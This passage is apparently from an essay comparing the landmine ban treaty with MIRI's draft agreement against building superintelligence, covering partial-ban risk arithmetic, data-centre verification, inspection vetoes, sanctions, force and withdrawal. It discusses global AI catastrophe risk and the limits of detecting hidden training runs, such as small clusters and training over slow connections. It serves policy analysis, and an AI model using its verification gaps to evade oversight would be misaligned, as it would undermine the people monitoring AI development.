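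All five governments said Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. They have a reasonable case. Russia never accepted the ban and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine, so a member fighting Russia would be giving up a weapon its enemy used freely. Russian minefields also did much to slow Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and a small army with a long border might hope to slow an invader in the same way. But those minefields contained many antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows.

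Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, thinks these governments want to show their citizens that they are doing something. She told reporters that advanced equipment would be a better investment, because drones now dominate the war in Ukraine and mines cannot stop them. That is true, but Russia still needs soldiers to occupy towns, and it has often attacked with small groups on foot, which mines can slow. Her stronger argument is that states wrote the treaty to protect civilians in wartime, when armies are most tempted to lay mines, so a rule that lapses whenever a member feels threatened would protect almost nobody. She contrasts the five with Lebanon, which joined during a conflict.

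Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a member at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Human Rights Watch says the treaty does not permit suspension and that Ukraine remains fully bound. Ukraine has since produced and used new antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

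Other members have criticized Ukraine without punishing it. Ukraine received 28% of the world's funding for mine clearance and related work in 2025. Donors could have withheld this money, but that would have punished Ukrainian farmers for a decision their government made while under attack.

The withdrawals have started to undo the treaty's greatest achievement, the destruction of members' mines. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, more than a quarter of the number all members have destroyed since 1999, and Polish officials have talked about exporting some to allies. Finland plans to produce a million. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reports that Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty, and that the major disarmament campaigns jointly condemned the landmine withdrawals.

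Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have expected most of this, since the five states stayed while they felt safe and left when they wanted the weapon. But need does not fully explain the withdrawals, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. The five also gave formal notice, waited six months and publicly explained their decisions. Finnemore and Sikkink take this kind of behaviour as a sign that a norm still has some force.

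### How much damage one hold-out can do

Croatia's cleared fields will stay safe despite Poland's new mines. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes problems like this, in which every country's contribution helps, from those in which a single country can undo the others' efforts, such as smallpox. As long as the virus was spreading in one country, travellers could carry it back to the others, so no country could safely stop vaccinating until Somalia had its last case in 1977.

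Landmine casualties depend roughly on how many mines armies lay. If use fell by 80%, a region with 10,000 casualties a year could expect about 2,000 once the older mines were gone. A partial ban on mines is therefore worth having, because armies that kept laying them would still injure people but could not undo the benefit to everyone else.

Whether a partial ban on AI is worth having depends on where one thinks the danger comes from. Suppose that five companies are each building a system with a 10% risk of causing a global catastrophe, and that these risks are independent, perhaps because each company might make its own mistake. With n companies and a risk of p each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

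Total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If five companies each carry an independent 10% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If four of them stop, it falls to 10%. But if all five use the same flawed method, they share a single 10% risk, and stopping four does not reduce it if the fifth finishes.

| Companies still building | Total risk if each has its own 10% risk | Total risk if all share one 10% risk |
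|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are illustrative, but they show why people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about a partial ban. Someone who thinks the risks are independent should welcome an agreement that stops four out of five companies, even if China or the United States stays out.

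The fall from 41% to 10% is probably too optimistic, though. By the selection argument, the companies that agree to stop are likely to be the careful ones, whose behaviour needed to change least. If four careful companies each carry a 5% risk and a reckless one carries 30%, the combined risk is about 43%, and it falls only to 30% when the careful four stop. The remaining company might also hire the others' researchers and win their customers. If it then built five systems, each with its own 10% risk, the combined risk would be back at 41%.

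MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. If one remaining developer is certain to build it, the others can only delay the catastrophe by stopping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's full draft agreement, estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

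Such a delay would be useful if researchers solved the safety problem in the meantime and the hold-out adopted their solution. Scher and colleagues expect solving it to take far longer, perhaps decades. For anyone who shares their view, a treaty without every capable country is close to worthless, and there is good reason to want the inspectors and penalties that the landmine treaty never had.

A partial agreement makes more sense for AI's everyday harms. A country that limits what chatbots may say to children protects its own children whatever its neighbours do.

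### Checking what a data centre is doing

The Landmine Monitor often learns of a violation because somebody has been hurt. If MIRI is right about the danger of AI, that would be too late for an AI treaty, so inspectors would have to detect a forbidden training run before it finished.

Citizens could do part of this work. One of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town, as Scher explained in his 2025 talk. Companies also tend to announce their biggest sites. A citizens' group could use satellite images and planning records to publish a yearly list, much as the Monitor publishes country profiles, and Scher and colleagues suggest paying for trials of this sort of research now. But its limits would soon show:

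- A site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide from anyone.
- Intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000.
- It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000.
- Below 100, finding a site may become quite difficult, yet the draft would put any cluster of more than 16 under monitoring.

Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. They can run an existing chatbot, which the draft permits, or train a forbidden successor. Satellite images cannot show which, so the draft would bring in inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and meters on the power supply. Inspectors could also have a sample of the declared work rerun elsewhere to check whether the results match.

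Another method uses a difference between training and everyday use. During a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly, but a small group can answer a user's question almost by itself. If engineers put slow connections between these small groups, the data centre could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at training. Scher warned that this might stop working if researchers got better at training over slow connections, which is one reason the draft also restricts that research. Where inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

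Chips that securely report their own activity would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think that good versions need another two to five years of research. Early inspectors would therefore need regular physical access, including to commercial and perhaps military sites. This has some precedent, since every commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident government inspectors. But those inspectors work for the US government, which under a ban would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

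Research would be even harder to check. In his August 2025 talk, Scher put the technical staff of the top AI companies at 1,000 or 2,000. The draft he published with his colleagues that November estimates about 5,000. Inspectors could interview a group of either size and keep track of where its members work, and the draft provides asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points and conceded that verification would look very different once AI systems did most of the research.

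### Who can order an inspection

Under the draft, a country accused of hiding a data centre would have 24 hours to allow a challenge inspection, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. In that time, a company could delete files but not remove 50,000 chips.

The weakness is in who has to agree. MIRI would have an Executive Council approve each inspection unanimously, and at first the council would consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The earlier version that If Anyone Builds It published required only a majority of fifteen members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI cites as its model, is stricter still: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. (Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.)

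MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto over inspections by letting the United States and China each verify compliance with their own spies and satellites, and by giving both everything the inspectors learn. Vetoing an inspection would also look like an admission of guilt. But a government that suspected its rival of building superintelligence would want to inspect the site, and the draft would let the rival refuse.

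| | Mine Ban Treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checking | Members report on themselves, and campaigners publish the Landmine Monitor | Continuous monitoring of all large groups of AI chips |
| Suspected cheating | A majority can send a fact-finding mission | The Executive Council must agree unanimously to an inspection |
| Penalty for a government | None beyond criticism | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, attack |
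| Countries outside | Campaigners criticize them | Members refuse to sell them AI chips and may attack dangerous projects |
| Leaving | Six months' notice, except during a war | Twelve months' notice and surrender or destruction of the chips |

### Penalties, force and withdrawal

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that a treaty needs stronger enforcement the more it asks of its members. In its simplest form, a government that cares only about its own advantage will comply if:

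Chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

If a government expected a forbidden AI system to bring it $1 trillion and thought it had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2 trillion to deter it. Most countries had so little to gain from cheating on the landmine ban that the prospect of being reported in the Landmine Monitor was enough to deter them. This was no longer enough for Ukraine or the five countries that left the treaty.

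MIRI's draft starts with an incentive to join. Members could buy AI chips from one another under supervision, while non-members normally could not buy any. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and Barrett considers this an important reason nearly every country joined. The incentive would be strong for a country that imports its chips, but much weaker for China, which is building its own supply.

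If a country broke the rules, the council could call for sanctions or demand that it give up hardware. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. Other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents.

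The draft presents such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that has not signed it. The more serious objection is practical, because the threat would be most believable against the countries least likely to build superintelligence first. Members might dare to bomb a data centre in a small country, but hardly one in the United States or China, where an attack could start a nuclear war.

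Scher and colleagues would answer that a government which understood the danger would not want to cheat, because the system would kill that government's citizens too. In the formula, its gain from cheating would be negative, so no penalty would be needed to deter it. They want force available against governments that do not believe this, but those governments are also the most likely to see an attack on their data centres as an attempt to keep them poor and weak.

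MIRI's proposal would let members withdraw if they decided that extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests, a condition that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a departing country would first have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable, and members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A government leaving to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips. The original council would have only two members, the United States and China, so if the United States wanted to leave, China would have to make it give up its chips and machines. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to build, and mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

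They suggest one remedy that would not depend on the departing country's goodwill. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's chips. Each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch during an unrelated quarrel, when its own banks and hospitals might rely on the same machines. The main draft does not include the switches.
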